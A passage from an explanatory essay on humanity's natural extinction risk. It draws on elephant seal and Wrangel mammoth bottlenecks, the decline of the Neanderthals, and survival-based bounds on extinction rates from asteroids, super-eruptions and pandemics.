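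The researchers looked for effects on health in 219 young seals that had died at a rescue centre in California. The more inbred seals did not weigh less or have thinner blubber, and they were no more likely to have died of an infection. But the sample included only young seals that had been ill or injured enough to need rescue, so the comparison could miss harm that kills pups before anyone finds them or that affects adults. Hoffman and colleagues cite a separate study by Hoelzel and colleagues, which found that more inbred females had fewer offspring over their lives.

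Northern elephant seal genomes show both purging of harmful mutations and lasting damage. A northern elephant seal carries about 236 probably harmful mutations on average, compared with 366 in a southern one. But it has two copies of about 202 of them, compared with 164 in the southern species, and a harmful mutation usually does most damage when both copies of a gene are affected.

### How close did the seals come?

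Hoffman and colleagues also simulated the crash to see how often the species would have died out. They ran 100 simulations for each of five limits on how many seals could live during the bottleneck:

| Maximum number of seals during the bottleneck | Simulated populations that died out |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 250 | 41% |
| 500 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0% |

The simulated populations fell well below these limits. The two that survived a limit of 100 fell to 7 and 12 animals, and those that survived a limit of 250 fell to 23 on average. The results under both limits match the historical counts reasonably well. A limit of 250 is more believable because the real seals survived, and 59% of the simulated populations survived at that limit, compared with only 2% at a limit of 100.

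With a limit of 500, numbers fell to about 164 on average and no population died out in 100 runs. A few hundred animals therefore made the difference between near-certain extinction and a good chance of survival. The true extinction risk could still be up to about 3%, and the simulations covered only the bottleneck and the recovery, so they do not show that 164 animals would be safe for thousands of years.

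When the researchers removed harmful mutations from the simulation, none of the populations died out, even at a limit of 50. The simulated seals went extinct only when inbreeding added to the effects of chance in births and deaths. The exact percentages depend on how many harmful mutations the simulated seals started with and how damaging these were, which nobody can measure directly in the seals of 1800.

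The seals also recovered quickly, growing from 350 to 225,000 in 88 years, or about 7.6% a year. Vaesen and colleagues estimate that a population with the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers would grow by about 0.8% a year. At that rate, the same recovery would take about 800 years. People reduced to a few hundred would therefore remain vulnerable to a second disaster for much longer than the seals did.

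Northern elephant seals are still vulnerable, even though they are now numerous. The University of California reports that seven weaned pups in Año Nuevo State Park tested positive for H5N1 bird flu, the first known cases in the species. In 2023, the disease killed large numbers of southern elephant seals in Argentina. Hoffman and colleagues warn that the loss of genetic diversity may make it harder for northern elephant seals to adapt to new threats.

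### The mammoths of Wrangel Island

The last woolly mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia. Rising seas cut the island off from the mainland about 10,000 years ago, and the mammoths there survived until about 4,000 years ago. In a 2024 study in *Cell*, Marianne Dehasque, Love Dalén and colleagues compared 14 mammoth genomes from the island with seven from mainland Siberia, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What Killed the Last Woolly Mammoths*.

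Stockholm University's *New genetic study reveals the woolly mammoths' journey towards extinction* puts the number of founders at fewer than ten, and Science News' *The last woolly mammoths offer new clues* puts it at eight at most. The population grew to 200 or 300 within about 20 generations and stayed that size for thousands of years.

Earlier research had suggested that inbreeding slowly destroyed the Wrangel Island mammoth population. *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island* compared a mainland mammoth from 45,000 years ago, when the effective population size was about 13,000, with an island mammoth from 4,300 years ago, when it was about 300. The island mammoth had more damaging mutations. This fits a theory called mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations shrink a population and then build up faster because it is smaller.

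Dehasque and colleagues used 14 island genomes from different dates to follow genetic changes over time, whereas two genomes can show a difference but not when it arose. The most harmful mutations became rarer, probably because the animals that had them did not reproduce. Milder ones remained, and Stockholm University quotes Dalén as saying that the mammoths suffered from genetic diseases for hundreds of generations. Even so, their numbers did not gradually decline.

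The mammoths seem to have died out suddenly. Their population was still about 300 shortly before then, and people did not reach the island until about 400 years after they died out. In Advanced Science News, Dehasque suggests a disease outbreak, a big fire or one or two years with little food, but calls this speculation. The researchers could not obtain good enough DNA from the last 300 years, so the genomes they studied might not show what caused a decline in the final generations.

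Inbreeding may still have contributed to the mammoths' extinction. Vincent Lynch, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved in the study, told Science News that the results are strong evidence against a meltdown but do not completely rule it out. Mammoths with many mild genetic defects could have been less able to survive an epidemic or a bad winter. National Geographic describes the mutations as a contributing factor rather than the likely cause of the extinction.

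The Wrangel mammoths show that a population of a few hundred large, slow-breeding animals can last for thousands of years, even after starting from fewer than ten. But conditions on the island were favourable, with no predators, people or other grazing animals. Wrangel is also famous because its mammoths outlasted the other small groups stranded on islands. The average isolated herd of that size probably died out sooner.

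A long bottleneck does not always lead to extinction, and a species can also die out without one. *Genome Shows no Recent Inbreeding in Near-Extinction Woolly Rhinoceros Sample* describes a woolly rhinoceros that lived shortly before its species died out and whose parents were not close relatives.

### How many Neanderthals were there?

Neanderthals are a closer case to ours because they were people, and they lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that their effective population size was no more than 3,000 to 3,900 by about 400,000 years ago and stayed there almost until they died out. At a typical ratio of effective to census size, that would mean 10,000 to 13,000 people. An archaeological estimate gives a wider range of 5,000 to 70,000.

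These people were divided into groups that often had little contact. Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026), in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*, sequenced the genome of a man who lived in southern Siberia about 110,000 years ago. They measured how much of his genome had two identical copies because his parents were related, and compared the result with other ancient people:

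| Individual or group | Share of genome with identical copies from related parents |
|---|---|
| Neanderthal man from Denisova Cave, Siberia | 24% |
| Neanderthal women from Denisova and Chagyrskaya Caves, Siberia | 20% each |
| Neanderthal woman from Vindija Cave, Croatia | 14% |
| Denisovan woman from Denisova Cave | 4% |
| Early modern humans | 1–6% |

A child of first cousins in a large population is expected to inherit the same DNA from both parents, passed down from a shared ancestor, in about 6% of its genome. The Siberian Neanderthals had recent ancestors who were closely related to each other, and they probably belonged to groups of fewer than 50 people. Neanderthal groups in the west were larger.

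Neanderthals had about as little genetic variation as northern elephant seals do now. The two genome copies of a Neanderthal man from Siberia differ at about 1.2 letters in every 10,000, compared with 1.8 in the seals and 6 to 8 in early modern humans. The seals lost much of their variation in a few generations of slaughter, while the Neanderthals had lived in small groups for hundreds of thousands of years.

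### Was their DNA getting worse?

Some researchers have blamed inbreeding for the Neanderthals' extinction. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón* argues that unusual bones in a Neanderthal group from northern Spain support this view. Vaesen and colleagues also cite an estimate that harmful mutations made Neanderthals at least 40% less fit than modern humans on average, where fitness means success in surviving and reproducing.

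The last Neanderthals in north-western Europe, however, probably lived in larger or better-connected groups than the Siberian Neanderthals. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals from ten sites in Belgium and France. The best-preserved genome came from a woman who lived at Goyet in Belgium about 45,000 years ago. It had none of the very long stretches of identical DNA that appear when close relatives have children.

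The researchers also compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful mutations, and found no significant increase over time and no fall in genetic variation. They conclude that a gradual genetic decline was not the main cause of the extinction. The comparison relies on only a few good genomes, so it could miss a modest change. Neanderthals may have had poor genetic health throughout their history, but a handicap they had lived with for hundreds of thousands of years does not explain why they disappeared when they did.

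### Could small numbers alone have ended the Neanderthals?

Vaesen and colleagues tested whether Neanderthals could have died out even if they were just as capable as modern humans and did not compete with them. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people, using birth rates from recent hunter-gatherers and death rates from a standard life table. Each person had some probability of having children or dying each year. They ran each version of the simulation ten times, for up to 10,000 simulated years.

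In their first test, Vaesen and colleagues added inbreeding. They measured its strength by the number of hidden mutations per person that would be fatal in two copies. This number is between 0.6 and 3.2 in modern humans. At those levels, inbreeding endangered only the populations that started with 50 people. They conclude that inbreeding alone was unlikely to have killed off the Neanderthals, because even if the Neanderthals had lived in 100 isolated bands of 50, every band would have had to be unlucky enough to die out.

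Next they tested Allee effects. In their equation, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

p × N/(N + A)

where N is the population size and p is the share who would give birth without any Allee effect, here one in three. A measures the strength of the effect and is the population size at which the birth rate falls to half of p. With 1,000 people, all ten simulated populations died out when A was 301. At that value, women initially have a child about every four years instead of every three, but the gap grows as the population shrinks. At an A of 200, at least one of the ten populations died out.

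Vaesen and colleagues point out that hunter-gatherers commonly go about four years between births, with intervals ranging from 2.3 to 5.4 years. They conclude that Allee effects were probably a key factor in the Neanderthals' extinction, and perhaps a sufficient one. When they combined Allee effects with strong inbreeding, the inbreeding made extinction easier only in the smallest populations and made almost no difference in populations of 500.

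These results show that Allee effects could have been fatal if they were strong enough, but nobody knows how strong they were. A four-year gap between births may have many causes, such as long breastfeeding, and hunter-gatherers with such gaps are not necessarily dying out. The argument is also harder to believe for a large population. In Vaesen and colleagues' simpler model, which leaves out chance events, a population of 70,000 goes extinct when the birth interval reaches 3.84 years. Under their equation, this requires A, the population size at which the birth rate is halved, to be nearly 20,000. Women in a band of 30 might struggle to find partners or help with their children, but it is harder to see why the birth rate would be halved with 20,000 people alive, unless they were very thinly spread.

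*Living on the edge*, another modelling study, reaches a similar conclusion from survival rates. In its model, a fall of 0.4% in the survival of the youngest children drives the Neanderthals extinct in 10,000 years, and a fall of less than 1.5% does so in under 2,000 years. Those changes are too small for archaeologists to detect.

But a small, permanent disadvantage would destroy a large population almost as surely as a small one. A population of 70,000 that shrinks by about 0.11% a year disappears after roughly 10,000 years. At the same rate, a population of 7 million lasts only about 4,000 years longer. The model leaves out the fact that a shrinking population often has more food per person, which helps it recover. It therefore shows how small a disadvantage could end a population that cannot recover, but it doesn't measure how dangerous it is to number 70,000.

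The Neanderthals' long survival is the main difficulty for any explanation of their extinction based on population size alone. If their population had a 10% chance of dying out every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 2% chance of lasting from 400,000 to 40,000 years ago. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can persist for a long time and then die out by chance. That is possible, but then the Neanderthals' extinction soon after modern humans arrived would be a coincidence.

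### A narrow escape in the cold

The Neanderthals had already survived a severe drop in population more than 20,000 years before they died out. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) analysed 59 mitochondrial DNA sequences, ten of them new. Of the 22 Neanderthals who lived between about 57,000 and 40,000 years ago, 20 belonged to a single maternal lineage, whereas earlier Neanderthals belonged to several.

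That lineage began to branch about 65,000 years ago (95% range 76,000 to 56,000), when Europe was in a cold, dry phase of the last ice age. The researchers also mapped Neanderthal sites by 10,000-year period. From 80,000 years ago, the sites became concentrated in fewer places, and between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago they were densest in southern France. Later sites again covered most of western Eurasia. Fotiadou and colleagues infer that a group in south-western France survived the cold and that its descendants spread across Europe, largely replacing the older maternal lineages.

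The researchers tested whether uneven digging could have produced this pattern. In one test, they repeatedly drew equal numbers of sites from each period, and the later sites still covered a wider area. This strengthens the evidence for the spread, though cold could also have changed where people camped and which sites survived.

The DNA evidence for replacement is less secure, because mitochondrial DNA is a small part of the genome. A maternal lineage, like a male one, can take over by chance without a disaster. Fotiadou and colleagues accept that a long period of small effective population size could explain the loss of lineages just as well as a sudden bottleneck. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the Y chromosomes of late Neanderthals went back to common ancestors about 118,000 years ago rather than forming a single recent group, so at least some older male lineages survived the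 cold period. Complete nuclear genomes from more Neanderthals would show how much of the population was replaced.

If the reconstruction is broadly right, Neanderthals lost most of their range and then recovered it. They did not recover from a second decline. Fotiadou and colleagues estimate that the effective population size began to fall rapidly about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago.

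### Climate, small numbers or competition?

Climate was hard on Neanderthals at times, but it does not alone explain why they failed to recover the last time. They had already lived through several ice ages, including the cold phase that confined many of them to southern France. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* describes a debate in which both sides give climate a decisive role in the disappearance of Neanderthals from Spain and Portugal. Some researchers think they died out there about 48,000 years ago during a Heinrich event, a period of severe cold in and around the North Atlantic. Others think some survived in refuges until the next such event, about 39,000 years ago, or even later.

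The Neanderthals also faced a new factor, the arrival of modern humans, whom Bossoms Mesa and colleagues place in north-western Europe from about 47,000 years ago, shortly before the Neanderthals' final decline. Modern humans may have taken the best hunting grounds or used them more efficiently. Models that give modern humans such an advantage predict that the Neanderthals go extinct, but Vaesen and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, because those models assume the advantage. Archaeologists still disagree about whether modern humans had better tools or social networks at the time.

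Modern humans could have caused the Neanderthals' extinction without being superior to them. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern human groups settled between Neanderthal groups and isolated them from one another. A connected population of several thousand would then have become many separate bands, each small enough for inbreeding, Allee effects and bad luck to matter. They also cite a model by Kolodny and Feldman in which neither species has a competitive advantage, but more people migrate from Africa into Europe than in the other direction, so modern humans eventually replace the Neanderthals.

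Disease and violence are other possible causes. *Living on the edge* describes both as plausible causes of local losses, but argues that Neanderthals were too thinly spread for either to have killed them everywhere. It also finds that a new disease that reduced infant survival by 10% would have wiped them out much faster than the archaeological record suggests.

Another hypothesis is that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* proposes that small groups of modern humans repeatedly arrived and interbred with Neanderthals until little distinctively Neanderthal ancestry remained. If this happened mainly inside Neanderthal groups, late Neanderthals should often have had recent modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and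 none shows such ancestry. By contrast, all 13 sequenced genomes from modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago show some Neanderthal ancestry.

One explanation is that children of mixed couples usually grew up with modern humans. Neanderthal groups would then have lost potential parents without gaining any. This could have contributed to their decline, but interbreeding may not have been common enough to cause it by itself.

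Neanderthals most likely died out from a combination of causes, with the arrival of modern humans as the deciding factor. Small, scattered groups and repeated cold periods left them vulnerable, but they had survived both for a very long time. Their final decline began soon after modern humans entered their range. This timing makes explanations that leave out modern humans less convincing, but it does not prove that modern humans caused the extinction, and the dates are not precise enough to follow what happened valley by valley.

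### Does the loss of the Neanderthals count as natural?

Stone Age hunters who compete for game are part of nature in the ordinary sense. If one species of wolf displaced another, biologists would call that a natural extinction. The loss of the Neanderthals also had nothing to do with modern technology, so it does not belong in the same category as nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

An estimate of how often human species died out in the past should include the Neanderthals, but their extinction should get less weight in an estimate of the risk that asteroids, volcanoes, climate and natural disease pose to humanity now. Those causes may not have been enough to wipe out the Neanderthals without competition from another human species. Our distant ancestors faced that competition too, and might have lost, but no other human species exists today.

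Leaving the Neanderthals out altogether would be wrong, since cold and small numbers probably contributed to their extinction. But those causes acted on perhaps 5,000 to 70,000 people in one part of the world. Even a disaster that killed 99.9% of the people alive today would leave more than 8 million, over 100 times the highest estimate for the Neanderthals. The survivors would face other problems, such as the loss of farming and industry, but a shortage of mates or the bad luck of a few families would not be enough to end the species.

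## What the length of human survival says about the natural extinction rate

The length of time humans have already survived is more useful for estimating our natural extinction rate than the fates of seals, mammoths and Neanderthals. Those cases help explain how small populations die out, but they are hard to turn into a yearly extinction rate for humanity. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural causes gave our species a 1% chance of extinction every century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about 1 in 540 million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower than 1% per century.

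The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in a 2015 talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?* He concluded that all natural causes together have less than a 1% chance of ending humanity each century, and probably less than 0.1%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, including Ord, later worked out the mathematics.

### Deriving the bound

The probability that a species survives t years at a yearly extinction rate μ is exp(−μt). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this formula to compare how well different rates predict humanity's survival so far. A rate close to zero makes that survival almost certain. At 1 in 100 million per year, for example, a species has a 99.8% chance of lasting 200,000 years.

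Higher extinction rates make long survival less likely. The chance of surviving t years falls to one in ten when exp(−μt) = 1/10, which gives μ = 2.303/t, where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. For 200,000 years, this rate is about 1 in 87,000 per year. For a one in a million chance of survival, μ = 13.8/t, or about 1 in 14,000 per year over the same period.

The bound depends on the date from which human survival is measured. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use four starting dates, and the table adds the equivalent chance per century in brackets.

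| Starting point | Years survived | Survival ten times less likely | Survival a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 (0.11%) | 1 in 14,000 (0.7%) |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 (0.4%) |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 (0.04%) | 1 in 43,000 (0.2%) |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 (0.011%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) |

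This method's great advantage is that it covers hazards nobody has discovered. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord points out that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and only in 1980 proposed that one killed the dinosaurs. A 1950 list of natural dangers would have left out one of the most important. But an undiscovered hazard that often killed whole species would also have made our long survival unlikely, so the bound already includes it.

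### Why a bound is not an estimate

Judged only by how well it predicts survival, the best estimate of the extinction rate is zero, not 1 in 87,000, because a lower rate always makes survival more likely. The record is also nearly useless for telling low rates apart. An annual rate of 1 in 10 million gives a 98% chance of lasting 200,000 years, and a rate of 1 in a billion gives 99.98%.

The first bound also doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000. That probability depends on a prior, meaning how plausible each rate seemed before considering the evidence. If there were good reason to think a rate of 1 in 87,000 was a hundred times as plausible as a rate near zero, it would still be ten times as plausible after taking our survival into account.

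The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every rate as equally plausible. Combining it with the survival record gives each rate a probability density of t × exp(−μt). The mean is 1/t, so 200,000 years of survival implies an expected rate of 1 in 200,000 per year, or 0.05% per century. The rate has an even chance of being below 1 in 290,000 and a 10% chance of being above 1 in 87,000. With this prior, the relative likelihood of a rate happens to equal the probability that the true rate is higher.

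But a uniform prior is hard to defend. It makes a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 ten times as plausible as one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, only because the first range is wider. Someone who has no idea of the right order of magnitude might prefer to give each tenfold range the same weight. The expected rate then falls to about 1 in 1.1 million if the possible rates run from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, and to about 1 in 2 million if they start at 1 in 10 billion.

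The same 200,000 years of survival therefore gives expected rates that differ by a factor of ten, depending on the prior. The upper limit depends much less on that choice, and a rate above 1 in 14,000 is extremely improbable under any of these priors.

### Our species or our genus?

Measuring survival from the origin of the genus *Homo* instead of *Homo sapiens* makes the bound ten times tighter. But most species in the genus died out. The genus survives as long as at least one of its species does, so it can last much longer than a typical species. Suppose three human species each had an independent extinction rate of 1 in 500,000 per year. It would take about 917,000 years on average for all three to disappear, and longer if new species branched off in the meantime.

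The survival of our own ancestors throughout those 2 million years is a poor guide to the danger they were in, because we are picking out a line of descent that we already know survived. Every living thing has an unbroken line of ancestors going back billions of years, including the last few members of a species that will be gone next year.

The genus record is more convincing for global disasters. An asteroid impact severe enough to kill every member of one widespread human species would probably have killed the others too, and no such impact has happened in the past 2 million years. For this kind of hazard, 1 in 870,000 is a reasonable bound.

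For regional hazards, such as a drying climate or a rival species, the record of *Homo sapiens* is the better choice, but its exact length is uncertain. The people whose fossils were found in Morocco may have had a more primitive braincase than people today, which is a reason to be cautious about dating the species from 315,000 years ago. The bound of 1 in 87,000 is therefore the safest for all natural causes together, though regional hazards matter less now that large numbers of people live on every continent except Antarctica.

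### Other mammals and other humans

The fate of other species is a useful check, because a mammal that died out 10 million years ago had little influence on whether anyone would be here to count it. Biologists usually express extinction rates as the number of extinctions per million species per year. One extinction per million species per year is the same as a 1 in a million chance per year for a typical species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected these estimates:

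| Group and type of evidence | Extinctions per million species per year | Yearly rate for one species |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals, highest fossil estimate | 1.8 | 1 in 560,000 |
| Mammals of the last 66 million years, fossils | 0.4 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Primates, family trees based on DNA | 0.22–0.36 | 1 in 4.6 million to 1 in 2.8 million |
| Mammals, family trees based on DNA | 0.023 | 1 in 43 million |

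The DNA-based estimates are controversial because biologists have to infer how many species died out from a family tree made up mostly of surviving species. In *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) tested the method with simulations and found that its errors partly cancel out over many family trees. They concluded that the typical rate for plants and animals is closer to 0.1 than to the traditional benchmark of 1. At 0.1, a species has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying out each year.

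All of these rates are well below 1 in 87,000. But the highest, 1 in 560,000, is slightly above the bound from the genus record, as we would expect if the survival of a genus understates the danger to a single species.

Hominins, which include humans and their extinct upright-walking relatives, are a closer comparison. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median lifespan for hominin species of 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 years after a correction for missing fossils. If the extinction rate μ is constant, the median lifespan is 0.693/μ, which gives rates of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million per year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and *Homo habilis* about 700,000.

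Hominin species seem to have died out faster than typical mammal species, but some probably disappeared because of competition from our species. Others may have evolved gradually into a species with a different name, which looks like extinction in the fossil record. Climate, volcanoes and disease were therefore probably less dangerous to hominins than the time each species lasted suggests.

Humans today differ from typical mammals in ways that mostly reduce our risk of extinction. We are numerous, live in many habitats and eat almost anything. But large animals that reproduce slowly, as we do, are sometimes more likely to go extinct.

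### Asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars

The bounds would be wrong if some natural disaster that kills everyone happened every 10,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked up how often the most dangerous known events occur.

| Event | Average interval (years) |
|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 or 1.1 million |
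| Flood basalt | 32 million |
| Dangerously close supernova | 100 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million |
| Mass extinction of any size | 30 million |
| One of the five largest mass extinctions | more than 100 million |

A flood basalt is a vast outpouring of lava that can last hundreds of thousands of years. A gamma-ray burst is a narrow beam of radiation from a rare kind of exploding star or two colliding neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars.

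Super-eruptions are the only events in the table that may happen more often than once in 87,000 years, and the two estimates for them differ by a factor of more than 60. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the longer interval from *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (2004), but that study gives a minimum rate of about 1.4 eruptions per million years, or one every 700,000 years. The rate is a minimum because the study counts only the eruptions geologists have found, and over 36 million years erosion and later deposits have destroyed or buried the evidence of many others.

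Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, tried to correct for eruptions missing from the record. Fewer eruptions are known from earlier periods, and they attribute most of this difference to gaps in the record rather than to less volcanic activity. They therefore counted smaller eruptions only in recent periods for which the record looks complete, but went back 100,000 years for the largest and allowed for some that geologists have missed. They estimate that a super-eruption happens every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

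If that is right, our species has lived through about 12 super-eruptions. If each had a 17% chance of killing everyone, surviving all 12 would be about ten times less likely than if they had been harmless, so the real chance is probably lower. The survival of the genus through more than 100 such eruptions would lower the estimate further, to about 2%.

Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, identified 75 sulphur layers in Antarctic ice that correspond to eruptions at least a tenth as large as a super-eruption, all of which humanity survived. Toba threw out about 13 times the minimum amount of material for a super-eruption, yet the lake mud from East Africa suggests less than two years of drought there. Super-eruptions are therefore much more frequent than any extinctions they could cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025),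 in *Extinction of the human species*, report that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could end humanity.

Estimates for large asteroids have changed too. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, expects an asteroid about 3 km wide to hit the Earth about every 10 million years. Larger asteroids are rarer, so 5 km asteroids should hit less often than that, but the older figure in the table implies one every 6 million years. Ord puts the chance of being hit by an asteroid more than 10 km wide, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, at about 1 in 1.5 million per century. RAND thinks such an impact would kill everyone if people had not prepared for it, while ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention researchers who expect some groups to survive.

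Astronomers have also found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km wide, and none of these is on course to hit us in the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the remaining chance of such an impact this century at 1 in 120,000, compared with the 1 in 5,000 implied by an average interval of 500,000 years between impacts. Comets are harder to track. RAND puts the risk of a comet impact at less than 1% of the asteroid risk, but Ord notes that among objects 10 km wide, comets may be about as likely to hit us as asteroids.

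Adding the rates for 5 km asteroids, flood basalts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts gives a total of about 1 in 4.7 million per year, or 0.002% per century. This is a rough upper figure for the extinction risk from known physical disasters, because it assumes that every one of them would kill everyone. It is an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate. It uses the older, higher asteroid rate, but it leaves out super-eruptions, disease and anything scientists have yet to discover.

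### Ord's estimate

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, Ord gave best guesses as well as bounds. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Ord's estimate of total natural risk as 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year. Nearly all of this comes from supervolcanoes, which Ord also puts at 1 in 10,000 per century. Asteroids and comets add 1 in a million, and exploding stars 1 in a billion.

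These numbers cover existential catastrophes, which include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Ord calls them subjective and intends them only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

An extinction rate of 1 in a million per year fits our species' record well, since it gives an 82% chance of surviving 200,000 years. It fits the longer record of our genus less well, since it gives only a 13.5% chance of surviving 2 million years. Ord's figure for supervolcanoes looks too high as an estimate of extinction alone, given Toba's mild effects in East Africa and volcanologists' doubts. It is easier to defend as an estimate that includes the collapse of civilisation, because Stone Age people had no civilisation that an eruption could destroy.

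### Natural pandemics

Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at another 1 in 10,000 per century but leaves it out of the natural total. People now help new diseases start and spread, so our ancestors' survival is less reassuring about disease than about asteroids.

Manheim (2018) develops this objection in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*. Earlier researchers had argued that extreme natural pandemics must be rare because history contains almost none. Manheim replies that historical data are a biased sample and that the risk changes over time, so the probability of a very large pandemic is more uncertain than these researchers assumed.

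A deadly disease 100,000 years ago might have killed everyone in a band of hunter-gatherers and then died out because it had nobody else to infect. Archaeologists would probably never know. The same disease could now reach every continent within days. Cities give it more people to infect, and a larger population has more contact with the wild and farmed animals that new diseases come from.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could make natural diseases more dangerous. But they calculate that for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction per year, modern conditions would have to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous under their most cautious bound, or 870 times under the bound from the genus record. Most of the risk would then come from the way people live now.

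Modern conditions seem to be making large outbreaks more common. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* describes a study that puts the yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as the 1918 influenza at 0.3% to 1.9%. According to the study, outbreaks of new diseases will probably become about three times as likely.

But the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, far short of extinction. To end humanity, a disease would have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this alone, though they think one could contribute to extinction alongside other disasters. Even the epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas, which by one estimate killed 90% of the Indigenous population,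 left survivors across two continents.

Experts have given higher estimates than Ord's. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would wipe out humanity before 2100, or about 1 in 184,000 per year. The record of our species allows a rate that high, but the rate is nearly five times the bound from the genus record, so it would be more believable if modern conditions had made disease several times as dangerous. The survey was informal and deserves little weight compared with the lack of any known way for a natural disease to kill everyone.

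### What bottlenecks add

Evidence of bottlenecks could in principle improve these bounds, because a species that often came close to extinction was probably in more danger than one that never did. The calculations below are illustrative and do not come from a published study.

If near-extinctions happen at a rate r and a share q of them are fatal, the extinction rate from this source is r × q. Survivors can find traces only of the nonfatal episodes, which happen at a rate of r × (1 − q). The extinction rate is therefore the rate of these nonfatal episodes multiplied by q/(1 − q).

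If there was one survived near-extinction in the past million years, the result depends heavily on q:

| Share of near-extinctions that are fatal | Implied extinction rate per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 9 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 90% | 1 in 110,000 |

If an episode has a 50% chance of causing extinction, each survived episode suggests one fatal episode over the same length of time, which gives an extinction rate of about 1 in a million per year. Assuming that only one episode was expected in that time, fatal or not, would halve the rate to 1 in 2 million per year. A 90% chance conflicts with the survival record, because a species would then have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of lasting a million years.

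A single event is also very little data. Even if we knew that exactly half of such events end in extinction, a standard 90% confidence interval for the natural extinction rate would run from about 1 in 20 million to 1 in 210,000 per year.

Nobody knows q for humans. In simulations by Hoffman and colleagues, elephant seal populations often died out after falling to a few dozen animals, but not when about 160 remained. If humans are at all similar, a q of one half is plausible for a crash to a few dozen people but far too high for a brief fall to several thousand.

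The number of near-extinctions is also doubtful. The proposed crash to 1,280 breeding individuals is the only candidate in the past million years that could have endangered all of our ancestors at once, and the evidence for it is weak. The Toba eruption, the exit from Africa and the fall in male lineages were not near-extinctions, so the best count is zero. In that case, we can't use bottlenecks to estimate the extinction rate separately, and have to rely on how long humans have survived and how often known hazards occur.

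Even if the population crash 930,000 years ago was real, it would be less alarming than it sounds, because humans survived the 117,000 years it lasted. If the extinction rate had been above 1 in 51,000 per year, or 0.2% per century, surviving that long would have been at most a tenth as likely as with a rate near zero.

A rate of 1 in 51,000 is a weaker bound than 1 in 87,000 because the period is shorter. But it applies to a population of perhaps a few thousand, which would have been much more vulnerable to a drought or an epidemic than billions of people are. If such a small group lasted that long, the ordinary natural hazards of the time cannot have been very deadly. This inference needs the same caution as any based on a line of ancestors picked out because it survived.

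The fall into the bottleneck would be more worrying than the bottleneck itself, since whatever caused it might have killed everyone. The calculation with r and q is meant to capture this danger, and it gives a rate of around 1 in a million per year for one such event. So even someone who accepts the crash as described has little reason to put the natural rate far above Ord's estimate.

### What has changed since the Stone Age

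The bounds apply today only if natural hazards have not become more dangerous. Most have probably become less so. Ord points out that our species spent about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years in Africa alone, so a change in that continent's climate might have threatened everyone. People now grow many kinds of crops in many climates, and they can store food, make vaccines and watch for asteroids. But Ord notes that the proposed methods of deflecting asteroids would not work on the very largest ones.

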